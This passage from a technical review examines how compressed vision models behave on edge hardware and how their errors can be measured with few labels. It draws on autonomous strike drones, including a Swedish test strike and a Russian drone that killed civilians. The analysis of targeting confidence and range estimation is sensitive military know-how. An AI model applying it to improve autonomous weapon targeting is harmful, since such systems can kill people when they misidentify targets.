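Rane also describes a check that needs no labels. Before conversion, the developer picks the 200 images on which the original model's top two probabilities are closest and records its answers. The converted model fails if it answers any of them differently. This check caught all 40 versions of the image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of answers on the full test, and raised no false alarms on the exact conversions. A unit could store the 200 images on each device and repeat the check after every software update. However, a failure shows only that the device's answers differ from the original's,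 not which are right.

Rane ran the phone packages on desktop processors, so the experiment does not cover differences between chips. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50 file on several processors and compared their predictions on 1,000 photographs. The predictions matched on all 1,000 for two processors that used the same integer routines. For pairs with different routines, they matched on 958 to 965, although accuracy was about the same. At full precision, they matched on every photograph for every pair Shin tested.

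In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) found no such differences. They ran 8-bit versions of two networks on two generations of Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and the outputs were identical to the last bit for all 500 photographs. The two boards used different instructions, but the software probably rounded in the same way on both. Whether devices give the same outputs therefore seems to depend more on the software routines than on the chip. This matters for units with a mixed stock of devices. Such mixes are common because, according to *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), embedded hardware can stay in service for more than five years.

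A model can lose nearly all its accuracy when a chip's software does not apply the model's settings. Shin ran an already quantized model on a Qualcomm AI processor. It compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy was 0.005 instead of 0.75 because the software had not applied the scale factors in the file. Models quantized with Qualcomm's own tools worked correctly. Testing a dozen labelled images on the device would almost certainly expose this failure, but testing on the developer's computer would not, however many images were used.

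The camera may affect reliability even more than the chip does. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room, photographed the same pictures with each phone, and classified the photographs with one unchanged network. Accuracy was similar across the phones, at 59% to 64%, but for about 15% of the pictures the network was right with at least one phone and wrong with another.

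Cidon and colleagues then varied one step at a time. When they processed the same raw photographs with two different programs, the network was right on one version and wrong on the other for 14% of the photographs. When they saved the photographs in four file formats, it gave both right and wrong answers for almost 10%. They found no evidence that the phones' processors or operating systems contributed much. These phones are old, but a drone maker who switches to a cheaper camera still changes what the network receives. Training on photographs from several phones or with added noise reduced the disagreements by up to 75%.

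### Speed and heat

Quantization can make a model slower on some processors. In Shin's tests, 8-bit ResNet-50 took 79 milliseconds per image on a Raspberry Pi 5, down from 145 at full precision. On a weaker processor, the i.MX8M-Nano, it took 1,123 milliseconds, up from 680. That processor has no instruction for multiplying and adding several 8-bit numbers at once, so the extra scaling and rounding adds more time than quantization saves.

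The software may also run different routines from the ones the developer requested. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a faster set from ONNX Runtime, which used the ordinary ones without reporting an error. They noticed only because they had recorded which routines each run used.

Compression that does make a model faster can also make it less precise. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) used a Raspberry Pi 4 to measure 44 cucumbers from camera images. Quantization to 8 bits cut the time from 117 to 89 seconds but raised the average error from 0.82 to 1.12 centimetres.

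Published speeds often come from tests too short for the device to heat up. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for drone images that processes 24.3 images a second on a Jetson Orin Nano. The paper gives 20 images a second as the usual minimum for drones flying below 30 kilometres an hour. The test used 1,200 images at about 41 milliseconds each, so it lasted less than a minute.

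In longer tests, heat can slow a device down. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a model that handles images and text became so hot after 14 to 17 minutes that its processor automatically slowed down, which cut the model's speed by about 24%. When the Pi used a separate AI chip instead, it ran about 30 °C cooler and lost no speed. A Jetson in the same study stayed below 65 °C. A 24% slowdown would reduce the drone detector's speed to 18.5 images a second, which is below the minimum.

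Devices cool less effectively in hot weather. *ThermE* (2026) tested a language model on a larger Jetson, the AGX Orin, at 48 °C. Between 45 and 150 minutes into the test, the model took 2.43 times as long as normal to begin an answer, although it then wrote the rest only 11% more slowly. A half-hour test would have missed the worst of the slowdown. The Raspberry Pi in *CucumberVision at the Edge* did not slow down in 30 minutes, but the room was at 21 °C.

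A late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. At 20 metres per second, a drone moves 0.6 metres in 30 milliseconds and 11 metres in 0.55 seconds. The longer delay is the worst case in *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), which tests a system that estimates a drone's position at sea from camera images. The system's network normally took 0.18 seconds per image on a Jetson. The researchers also tested it with 0.4 seconds, plus transmission time, because the Jetson's speed depends on the air temperature. Accuracy tests on stored photographs cannot detect the effect of delay, because the vehicle in a photograph does not move while the network processes the image.

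Heat can also affect parts of the drone unrelated to the model. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) explains that the graphics processor and the main processor usually share a chip or package. When the graphics processor overheats, the main processor may slow down too, which delays the control software.

One remedy is to switch to a lighter model as the device warms up. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) tested this mostly in simulation. Switching by temperature prevented the slowdown, but when the deadline was 25% looser, a simpler rule based only on delay produced more accurate answers on time. Changing models in flight also changes a drone's error rate and calibration, so a crew would need test results for every model on board.

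### Memory faults

A memory fault can alter a stored weight without causing a software error. For example, 4-bit quantization with a scale of 0.2 stores a weight of 0.82 as the integer 4, which represents 0.80. If radiation or a worn memory chip flips the first bit, binary 0100 becomes 1100, which is −4 in the usual code for signed integers, and the weight becomes −0.80. In a 16-bit floating-point number, the most damaging single-bit flip would turn 0.82 into about 53,700.

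Low-bit weights limit the damage from a single fault but make it harder to notice. A fault that changes a weight to 53,700 would probably ruin every answer, which someone would notice, while one that changes it to −0.80, an ordinary value, might affect only a few kinds of image. The scale factor is an exception, because software usually stores it with more bits and a fault there alters every weight that shares it.

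A device can check for such faults without labels. It calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the model, and compares it with the one recorded at installation. It has to check the copy in working memory as well as the stored file.

Published fault tests on devices do not always cover damaged weights. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) tested detectors on a Jetson Nano, and the weakest kept 89% of its detections on average and 70% in the worst case. But the faults appear to have been in the input images, so the result is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform with damaged weights.

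### A radio classifier on two devices

Ninan, Evans and colleagues, in *TinyRadio*, tested heavily pruned networks on a Jetson Orin Nano and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. One task was to recognise which of 27 types of modulation a radio signal uses, meaning how it encodes information. The other was to tell 20 laboratory transmitters apart by small differences in their signals. Pruning reduced the first network from 717,250 parameters to 12,921, or by 98.2%, and the second from 695,720 to 7,710. The accuracies were:

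| Version | Hardware | Modulation type | Transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Server | 97.76% | about 64% |
| Pruned | Server | 84.13% | 17.29% |
| Pruned | Jetson | 84.15% | 16.68% |
| Pruned and 8-bit | FPGA | 79.84% | 5% |
| Guessing | – | 3.7% | 5% |

Moving the pruned networks to the Jetson had almost no effect on accuracy. Nearly all the loss came from pruning, which raised the error rate on modulation types from 2% to 16%. The reason for pruning so heavily is unclear, since the original network takes up only 6 megabytes and the Jetson has 8 gigabytes of memory. A less heavily pruned version, with 83% of the parameters removed, still reached 93.9% accuracy.

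On the FPGA, the network could no longer tell the transmitters apart at all. Ninan and colleagues suspect that the FPGA software degraded the signals by converting them to 8 bits along with the network. The modulation signals were already in 8-bit form. If this explanation is right, testing the quantized network on the original signals would have missed much of the problem.

Ninan and colleagues argue that even the pruned network with 17% accuracy is useful. When they added up its confidence in each transmitter over 35 short stretches of signal, the correct transmitter had the highest total. The 1.5 milliseconds they report for this covers only recording the signal. At its measured speed of 607 stretches a second, the Jetson needs another 58 milliseconds to analyse the 35 stretches, so it could analyse less than 3% of a continuous signal as it arrives.

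Adding up the results also works only if the errors vary from one stretch of signal to the next. If the network consistently mistakes one transmitter for another, more signal increases its confidence in the wrong answer.

Both tests used favourable conditions. The modulation signals were simulated and excluded the noisiest examples. The transmitter recordings all came from a single day, so the networks were not tested in a new place or different weather.

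### Reports from the field

Accounts of real use rarely contain enough information to judge a compressed model:

| Case | Who reports it | Error rates and totals | Compression | Could a failure be traced to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish strike drone, January 2026 | AI developer and press | Position error and delay, but no detection errors or number of flights | Small detector, with no original model or number of bits given | No |
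| Plan to train on Ukrainian footage, June 2026 | Press | None yet | Not described | Nothing to assess yet |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian officials, through the press | One fatal crash, with no total number of flights | Not described | No |
| CLARKE, hurricanes in 2024 and exercise in 2026 | Its developers | Both, for the exercise | Not described | No |

#### The Swedish strike drone

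In January 2026, a drone at a snowy test site in Karlskoga, Sweden, detected several objects, ranked them, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. Scaleout, the Swedish company that developed the AI, describes the system in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The system ran YOLOv8 Nano, a small object detector, on a Jetson Orin Nano. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, emphasises that the drone needs no human input or outside communications.

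People were more involved than this suggests. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), which summarises Amir's report, adds that people set the mission, that a pilot stood by and that the radio link stayed on throughout. The pilot did not have to intervene. BAE Systems Bofors, the arms manufacturer that held the event, did not mention the strike in its press release.

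The drone depends heavily on its detector's confidence. It estimates a target's position from several images and gives more weight to the more confident detections. If it loses sight of a target, it flies to the last known position and starts its final approach once it detects the target again with enough confidence. If the detector is overconfident, the drone could therefore start its final approach towards the wrong object.

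A wrong label can also put the target in the wrong place, because the drone calculates distance from the size it expects a vehicle of that type to be:

$$\text{distance} = \text{focal length in pixels} \times \frac{\text{real length}}{\text{length in the image}}$$

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 6-metre vehicle that spans 60 pixels is 100 metres away. If the detector mistakes it for a 12-metre missile launcher, the drone places it at 200 metres. Scaleout's position error of 1 to 2 metres is therefore likely to hold only when the label is right, and the company does not report how often the label was right.

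A video of the system shows an identification probability of 89%, according to Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026). If the detector is calibrated, about one in nine such identifications is wrong. If it is not, the error rate cannot be inferred from that figure. One correct strike cannot establish the rate either, because a drone that picked the right target only half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single demonstration.

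Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog made detection harder. But the temperature was −18 °C, which helps to cool a processor, so the steady delay of about 30 milliseconds does not show that the delay would be as short or as steady on a summer mission.

The model may also change after the test. Scaleout's software lets each ground station retrain it on data from its own battalion. The software then combines the updates and sends the new version to the drones without manual work. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout and AI Verse, a French maker of synthetic training data, plan to improve models in the field this way. Scaleout does not explain who labels the battalion's data. If the detector labels it, combining the updates could spread one battalion's errors to the others.

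#### Ukrainian drone footage

Data can be plentiful even when few labels exist. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of video from the war to train AI for drones. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 100 companies already have access to Ukrainian battlefield footage through a government-backed platform.

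Labelling just one image per minute of the video by hand would mean labelling 30 million images. At ten seconds each, this would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. Developers will probably have to label a small sample or let models label most of the video, which risks confirmation bias.

The footage should still help, because it shows real vehicles, smoke and camouflage through real drone cameras, and it could be just as valuable for testing. If developers hold back whole months or sections of the front, they can measure how accurate a compressed model is on places and tactics missing from its training data. If they hold back random images instead, almost identical frames from the same flight will end up in both the training and the test set, and the measured accuracy will be too high.

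CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes what is so far only a plan to run small models on cheap chips, which developers can quickly retrain as the battlefield changes. It gives a range of up to 2 kilometres for locking on to targets, but a maximum range does not show how often the drone locks on to the wrong thing.

#### The crash in Zaporizhzhia

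On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone with a Jetson Orin on board killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) relies mainly on a New York Times report, whose sources were Ukrainian air defence commanders and the team that examined the wreckage. They say the drone flew without a pilot and chose its own target near the gas station, most likely the propane tanks. It failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded beside people sheltering there. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the event, according to Gizmodo.

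On this account, the drone may have recognised the tanks correctly but failed to avoid the building. The cause could have been its navigation, a slow processor, an obstacle that its software was not designed to detect, or a compressed model that performed worse than the original. Investigators could read the targeting code because the module was unencrypted. To show that compression was the cause, they would also need the original model and the camera images from the flight, so that they could run both models on those images.

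Incident databases cannot reliably replace such an investigation. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone struck the gas station.

No one can calculate a failure rate from published cases, because armed forces and companies choose what to disclose. Ukraine's 2024 attack with ten AI-controlled drones became public only two years later, and Small Wars Journal describes it as a one-off test. TechSpot reports a successful strike by the American start-up Scout AI, whose vehicles ran models of about 10 billion parameters, but this was also a single demonstration, in a closed test.

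#### CLARKE in disaster response

The best-documented case comes from emergency work. CLARKE's developers have published accounts of its use at two hurricanes in 2024 and of its errors, with totals, in the 2026 drone exercise. None of the likely causes of its wrong road results is related to compression.

CLARKE's published speed comes from a desktop computer with a 450-watt graphics card, so it is not yet an example of a compressed model on an edge device. A 15-watt module that needed the same energy for each map would take about an hour and three quarters instead of three and a half minutes. Newer chips may be more efficient, but a team that wanted results from a small device beside the drone would probably have to compress the model and test it again on that device.

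## Statistical validation with few labels or none

A drone unit has compressed its vehicle classifier and installed it on the device. Its first flights over a new area produced 5,300 images. An analyst picked 300 of these at random and labelled them, leaving 5,000 unlabelled. The unit wants to know how often the compressed model is wrong, and whether compression made it worse.

### What 300 labels can prove

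If the compressed model gets all 300 labelled images right, its true error rate may still be above zero. If the images are independent and the error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 4.9% at an error rate of 1%. The unit can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows around 50 errors in the other 5,000 images. When a test finds no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images, so the unit would need about 3,000 images without an error to lower it to 0.1%.

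The limit is much looser for rare vehicles. If only 10 of the 300 images show self-propelled guns and the model gets all 10 right, its error rate on guns could still be as high as 26%. The calculation also assumes the images are independent. If the 300 images are frames from one pass over 10 parked vehicles, they count as closer to 10 independent trials than 300.

A more realistic result would be 47 errors, or 15.7%. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 12% to 20%.

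### Testing for equivalence

Suppose the original model gets 45 of the same 300 images wrong, two fewer than the compressed model. A standard significance test would find no significant difference, but that does not show that the models are equally good, because a test on too few images can miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, the unit has to show that the difference is smaller than a margin it chose beforehand.

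Singh, who collected the 1,707 published comparisons of quantized models, recommends a paired version of this test:

1. Choose the equivalence margin before the test, for example 5 percentage points.
2. Run both models on the same labelled images.
3. Score each image +1 if only the compressed model is right, −1 if only the original is right, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the scores, which gives the difference in accuracy, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for it.
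5. Accept equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

In the example, the compressed model got 12 answers wrong that the original got right, and 10 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy differs from the original's by −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −3.2 to +1.9. The models are therefore equivalent within 5 points, but the unit cannot claim equivalence within 2.

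The number of images that the test needs depends on the churn, $p_d$, and the margin, $m$:

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh sets the first $z$ to 1.645, for a 5% risk of wrongly accepting equivalence, and the second to 0.842, for an 80% chance of passing. With 12% churn, the median in Singh's collection, a 2-point margin needs 1,855 images and a 5-point margin needs 297.

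These figures assume that the two models are equally accurate, and even then they are too low. The interval can miss the margin on either side, and with Singh's formula each side has a 20% chance of failing, so the test passes only about 60% of the time. The power formula in *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020), which concerns drug trials, confirms this. *Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018) gives a standard formula that allows for both sides by raising the second $z$ to 1.282:

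| Margin, in points | Images needed, Singh's formula | Images needed for a true 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,420 | 10,277 |
| 2 | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 5 | 297 | 412 |

If the compressed model is truly 1 point worse, showing that it is within a 2-point margin takes about 7,400 images, because the true difference is only 1 point below the margin.

Pairing still reduces the number of images needed. Singh calculates that, for a 2-point margin, the unit would typically need 1,855 images with pairing and 7,722 if it treated the two test runs as unrelated samples. Even so, about 71% of the published comparisons in the collection were too small to establish equivalence within 2 points or detect a difference.

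The unlabelled images help the unit plan how many labels it needs. Churn cannot be higher than the share of images on which the two models give different answers, which the unit can measure without labels. If the models disagree on 400 of the 5,000 images, churn is at most about 8%, and 300 labels are enough for a margin of 4.8 points.

### Conformal prediction

Equivalence tests judge a model as a whole. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each image, such as "tank or gun", and controls how often the sets contain the true answer. For a compressed model, the procedure in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* is:

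1. Freeze the compressed model and all its settings.
2. Run it on labelled images that nobody used to train, prune or tune it.
3. Give each image a score that is high when the model gave the true answer a low probability. A simple choice is 1 minus that probability.
4. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position $k$ as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here α is the share of misses the unit will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
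5. For each new image, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

For 90% coverage with 300 labels, $k$ is 301 × 0.9 = 270.9, rounded up to 271. If the 271st score is 0.85, the sets include every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.90 for "tank" and 0.05 each for "gun" and "truck" gets the answer "tank". If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, in the same order, the answer is "tank or gun".

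The method works because, if a new image comes from the same source as the 300, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 301 positions in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls among the lowest 271 is therefore 271 ÷ 301, or about 90%. This doesn't depend on how good the model is or whether its confidence is justified.

Higher coverage needs more labels. For 99% coverage with 99 labels, $k$ is 99, so the threshold is the highest score. With 98 labels, $k$ would still be 99, but there is no 99th score, so the method has to return every class for every image. The minimum is therefore 99 labels for 99% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. With the minimum number of labels, a single image sets the threshold. At 99 labels, about one in 20 such thresholds would cover less than 97% of new images.

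The guarantee is also an average over all classes, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. If guns make up 3% of the vehicles, the sets could miss every gun and still reach 90% coverage. The unit can set a separate threshold for each class, but its 10 labelled guns are only enough to guarantee 90% coverage of guns, since 95% takes at least 19.

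### When a valid guarantee is of little use

A poor model can meet a coverage target by returning very large prediction sets. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on sorting texts into 14 classes after removing half its weights. With the standard pruning method SparseGPT, the sets covered the true class 90.1% of the time but contained 10.1 classes on average. The paper then changed the pruning rule to protect the weights that most affect the conformal scores. Average set size fell to 8.6 at almost the same coverage, and accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6%.

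That is a real improvement, but a crew learns very little from an answer that leaves eight or nine of 14 classes open. A program that ignored the text could also reach 90% coverage by returning all 14 classes nine times out of ten and none the rest of the time, for an average of 12.6. An unpruned RoBERTa-base, an older and smaller language model, returned an average of only 1.4 classes on the same task at the same coverage. Huang likewise finds that conformal sets tend to be uninformative when the underlying model is small or poor. The unit should therefore ask for the average set size along with the coverage.

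The improved pruning rule would also be hard for the unit to copy, because it used 1,024 labelled examples for pruning, another 1,024 to choose settings and 1,024 more for the final threshold. Much of the gain seems to come simply from using labels, since other pruning rules that used them did nearly as well.

### Changed settings and changed data

A conformal threshold is specific to the exact model version and settings it was set with. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) set thresholds with one combination of numerical precision and temperature (the number that divides the raw scores) and then used them with another. They tested eight language models with 12 combinations, aiming for 90% coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, coverage with one low-temperature 4-bit setting was 90.2% when the settings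 matched. It averaged 63.9% when they did not, and fell to 50.8% with the worst mismatch. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

Most of the mismatches changed the temperature, often by a lot, so the averages do not show how much a change of precision alone would reduce coverage. On CommonsenseQA, the test from the Army-funded experiment, coverage fell less, from 91.2% to 82.7% on average. The safest course is to set the threshold using the installed model. For a drone that switches between models as it heats up, Doula and Mühlhäuser's results suggest either giving each model its own threshold or using the highest of those thresholds for all of them. Using the highest threshold restored coverage in nearly all their tests but made the sets larger.

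Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because a new image's score is no longer equally likely to take every position. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a limit on the loss of coverage when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data, plus a small term that shrinks with more labels. With a distance of 0.2, coverage could fall from a 90% target to about 70%. That distance is hard to estimate for images, and the limit does not apply if an enemy starts using decoys that look like tanks.

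*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested numerical predictions on seven datasets. Conformal coverage held on familiar data, declined under mild shift and collapsed under severe shift. No method that made a prediction for every case kept its target coverage under the most severe shift.

A unit without new labels could try to reset the threshold using the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) found in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that a version of this method reduced the loss of coverage on handwritten digits and small photographs, but made the prediction sets larger. Their guarantee depends on how far the distribution of images in each class has shifted, which the unit cannot check without labels.

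### What disagreement between the models shows

The unit can learn something about compression from the 5,000 unlabelled images alone, because only the 400 on which the two models disagree can make one more accurate than the other. If $e_o$ and $e_c$ are the error rates of the original and compressed models and $d$ is their disagreement rate, then

$$e_o - d \;\le\; e_c \;\le\; e_o + d$$

Suppose the original and compressed models disagree on 400 of 5,000 images. If the original gets 15% of the images wrong, or 750, the compressed model gets between 350 and 1,150 wrong, or 7% to 23%. It gets 350 wrong if it is right on all 400 disputed images, and 1,150 wrong if the original is right on all of them. This bound holds under any distribution shift.

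The unit estimated the original model's 15% error rate from 300 labels, so it has an interval of about 11% to 19%, which widens the range for the compressed model to about 3% to 27%. Low disagreement is good evidence that compression changed little, but not that either model is accurate. In a new area without labels, the original's error rate is unknown. If it is 40%, the same 8% disagreement puts the compressed model's error rate between 32% and 48%.

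### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Suppose the unit moves to a new sector and collects another 5,000 images, this time with no labels at all. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but an overconfident model will give too high a figure. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which counts how many answers fall below a chosen level of confidence. For the unit, it would work like this:

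1. Find the error rate on the 300 labelled images, which is 47 of 300.
2. Choose the confidence level that has exactly 47 of the 300 answers below it, for example 0.62.
3. Count the new answers below 0.62. If there are 1,100, the estimated error rate is 1,100 ÷ 5,000, or 22%.

The 47 low-confidence answers need not be the 47 wrong ones, as long as the number of low-confidence answers still matches the number of errors on new data. The method also tolerates some overconfidence. If the model's confidence is 0.80 whenever 0.62 would be justified, on both old and new images, the threshold moves to 0.80. In Garg and colleagues' tests on photographs and text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

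Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate error rates without labels under every kind of shift. Two sectors could produce identical images even though all the tanks are real in one and half are inflatable in the other. The model would give the same answers with the same confidence in both, so any method without labels would estimate the same error rate for both, although the true rates differ.

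The problem can arise without an enemy's deception. Suppose half the vehicles in the old data were trucks and half were tanks. From above, 90% of the trucks and 30% of the tanks looked boxy, and the model calls every boxy vehicle a truck. Its error rate was 20%. In the new sector, 84% of the vehicles look boxy, up from 60%. There are at least two possible explanations:

| What stayed the same | Calculation | Error rate in the new sector |
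|---|---|---|
| How trucks and tanks look, but 90% of vehicles are now trucks | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% | 12% |
| The chance that a boxy vehicle is a tank (25%) and that another vehicle is a truck (12.5%) | 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% | 23% |

The images are the same in both cases, so the unit needs outside knowledge to choose between 12% and 23%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the link between inputs and labels has not changed, as in the second row.

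*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (November 2026) shows how large the errors in label-free estimates can be. Researchers trained eight detectors on recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, each from a different hour, and tested each detector on 70 other recordings. They averaged the results so that mild and severe failures counted equally. Thresholded confidence misjudged the error rate by 27 percentage points when detectors only had to tell targets from waves, and by 31 to 32 points with five classes. The estimates were least accurate where the detectors failed most, and they usually understated the error rate.

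The researchers' own method compares the detector's outputs with the proportions of each class in the training data. For example, if half the radar cells really contain a target and the detector reports targets in only 20%, it must be wrong on at least 30% of the cells. The method's estimates were off by only 2 points with two classes and 6 with five.

This method works well when the proportions stay the same, as they probably did at one site over less than three days. In the Florida and Missouri drone exercise, where few buildings had any damage, it could flag a real drop in damage as model error. The researchers also acknowledge that it can miss errors that cancel out. If a model labels 100 trucks as tanks and 100 tanks as trucks, the proportions do not change.

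### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A few labels from the new sector resolve the ambiguity, and the unlabelled images can then make them go further. Suppose the unit labels 300 random images there, has 5,000 others, and wants to know what share of the vehicles are tanks. Prediction-powered inference starts with the model's answer for the unlabelled images and corrects it with the labelled ones:

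$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

$f$ is 1 if the model classifies a vehicle as a tank and 0 otherwise, $y$ is 1 if the human label is "tank" and 0 otherwise, $N$ is 5,000 and $n$ is 300. If the model classifies 32% of the unlabelled vehicles as tanks, the first part is 0.32. If it classifies 31% of the labelled vehicles as tanks but only 26% are, the correction is −0.05 and the estimate is 27%. The correction removes the model's bias even if the model is badly overconfident.

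The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track the truth. In the version that Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use for planning, a weight on the predictions limits the influence of a poor model. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

where $\sigma_Y^2/n$ is the variance with labels alone and ρ is the correlation between predictions and labels. If ρ² is 0.5, the 300 labels are worth about 568. If it is 0.9, they are worth nearly 2,000, and if it is 0.1, only 331. As a rule of thumb, Chen and colleagues say that the number of labels needed falls by roughly ρ², so a ρ² of 0.5 halves it.

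The unit can also use the method to estimate the compressed model's error rate, but it then needs something that predicts errors, such as disagreement with the original model. Suppose the two models disagree on 24 of the 300 labelled images, and the compressed model is wrong on 14 of those and on 33 of the other 276. The squared correlation between disagreement and error (ρ²) is then only 0.12, and the 300 labels give about the same precision as 338 labels would without the method. The method therefore helps much more with counting tanks, when the classifier is good, than with estimating the classifier's error rate.

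The labelled images must be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. Labels from the last sector would correct for the wrong errors. The unit must also not train the model on the labels it uses for the correction. If it does, the model's errors look too small and the confidence intervals come out too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated this mistake with 200 labels, and the coverage of 95% intervals fell to 87.1%. Cross-fitting, which splits the labels into groups so that no label helps train the model it corrects, brought coverage back to 94.0%. In the same simulations, a poor predictor used without a weight gave slightly wider intervals than the labels alone.

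### Choosing which images to label

Which images to label depends on what the unit wants to know. To compare the two models, it should concentrate on the disputed images. If the analyst labels a random 300 of the 400 disputed images, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy over all 5,000 is about ±0.4 points, compared with about ±2.6 points for 300 images picked at random from the whole collection. With the narrower interval, 300 labels can establish that the models are equivalent within 2 points on the 5,000 images, or show that the compressed model is worse.

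Labelling only the images where the two models disagree would be almost no help in estimating the compressed model's overall error rate, because 33 of its 47 errors in the example are on images where the models agree. The best plan for estimating the overall rate is to label about 35 disputed images and 265 others, which is close to a plain random sample and only slightly more precise.

An uneven sample also requires weighting each group's error rate by that group's share of the collection. Suppose the analyst labels 150 disputed images and 150 others, and finds errors in 58% of the disputed images and 12% of the others. The plain average is 35%, but disputed images make up only 8% of the collection, so the correct estimate is 0.08 × 58% + 0.92 × 12%, or about 16%. An analyst who labels only the images that look difficult, and keeps no record of how they were chosen, cannot make this correction.

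### Abstaining and passing on hard cases

A model that makes too many errors can still be useful if an analyst handles its hardest cases. Suppose the crew sends the analyst the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence. In the set of 300 labelled images, those 60 answers include 28 of the 47 errors. The other 240 include 19, so the error rate on the answers the crew acts on falls from 15.7% to 7.9%. With only 240 images, the true rate could still be about 11%. If the crew chose the 20% cut-off because it worked well on these same images, the result is too optimistic. It is better to choose the cut-off on one half of the labelled images and measure the error rate on the other.

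Conformal sets can serve the same purpose if the crew acts when a set has one class and asks for help when it has several. However, even with 90% coverage, more than 10% of the single-class answers can be wrong. If 200 of the 300 images get a single class and all 30 misses fall among them, 15% of those answers are wrong.

Devices can also refer inputs to a larger model instead of a person. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) describes a method, also included in Huang's thesis, for choosing which inputs a small model on the device may handle and which go to a larger one in the cloud. It uses statistical tests to control the average share of the device's answer sets that are as reliable as the cloud model's own. This standard is based on the cloud model's probabilities rather than the true labels, so if the cloud model assigns a high probability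 to an inflatable tank being real, the device can meet the standard by making the same mistake.

Referring low-confidence images to an analyst also takes time and a working link. At ten seconds an image, checking 1,000 of the 5,000 images would take almost three hours. Unfamiliar conditions may increase the share of low-confidence answers, and a rise from 20% to 35% would give the analyst 1,750 images to check. The rise is also a useful warning because it can be measured without labels.

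When the link is down, the software must not simply fall back on the small model's answers. The referred images are the ones it handles worst, and in the example it gets 28 of 60 wrong, or 47%. The options for the 300 labelled images, if the analyst is always right, are:

| Situation | Wrong answers used | Images without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Link working, analyst checks 60 images | 19 (6.3%) | 0 |
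| Link down, device uses its own answers | 47 (15.7%) | 0 |
| Link down, device abstains | 19 (6.3%) | 60 (20%) |

Abstaining reduces wrong answers, but the crew needs to decide in advance what to do when the model abstains. A strike drone should break off its attack, since it cannot wait hours for an analyst. A search team should visit a building that the model could not classify, because someone may be trapped inside.

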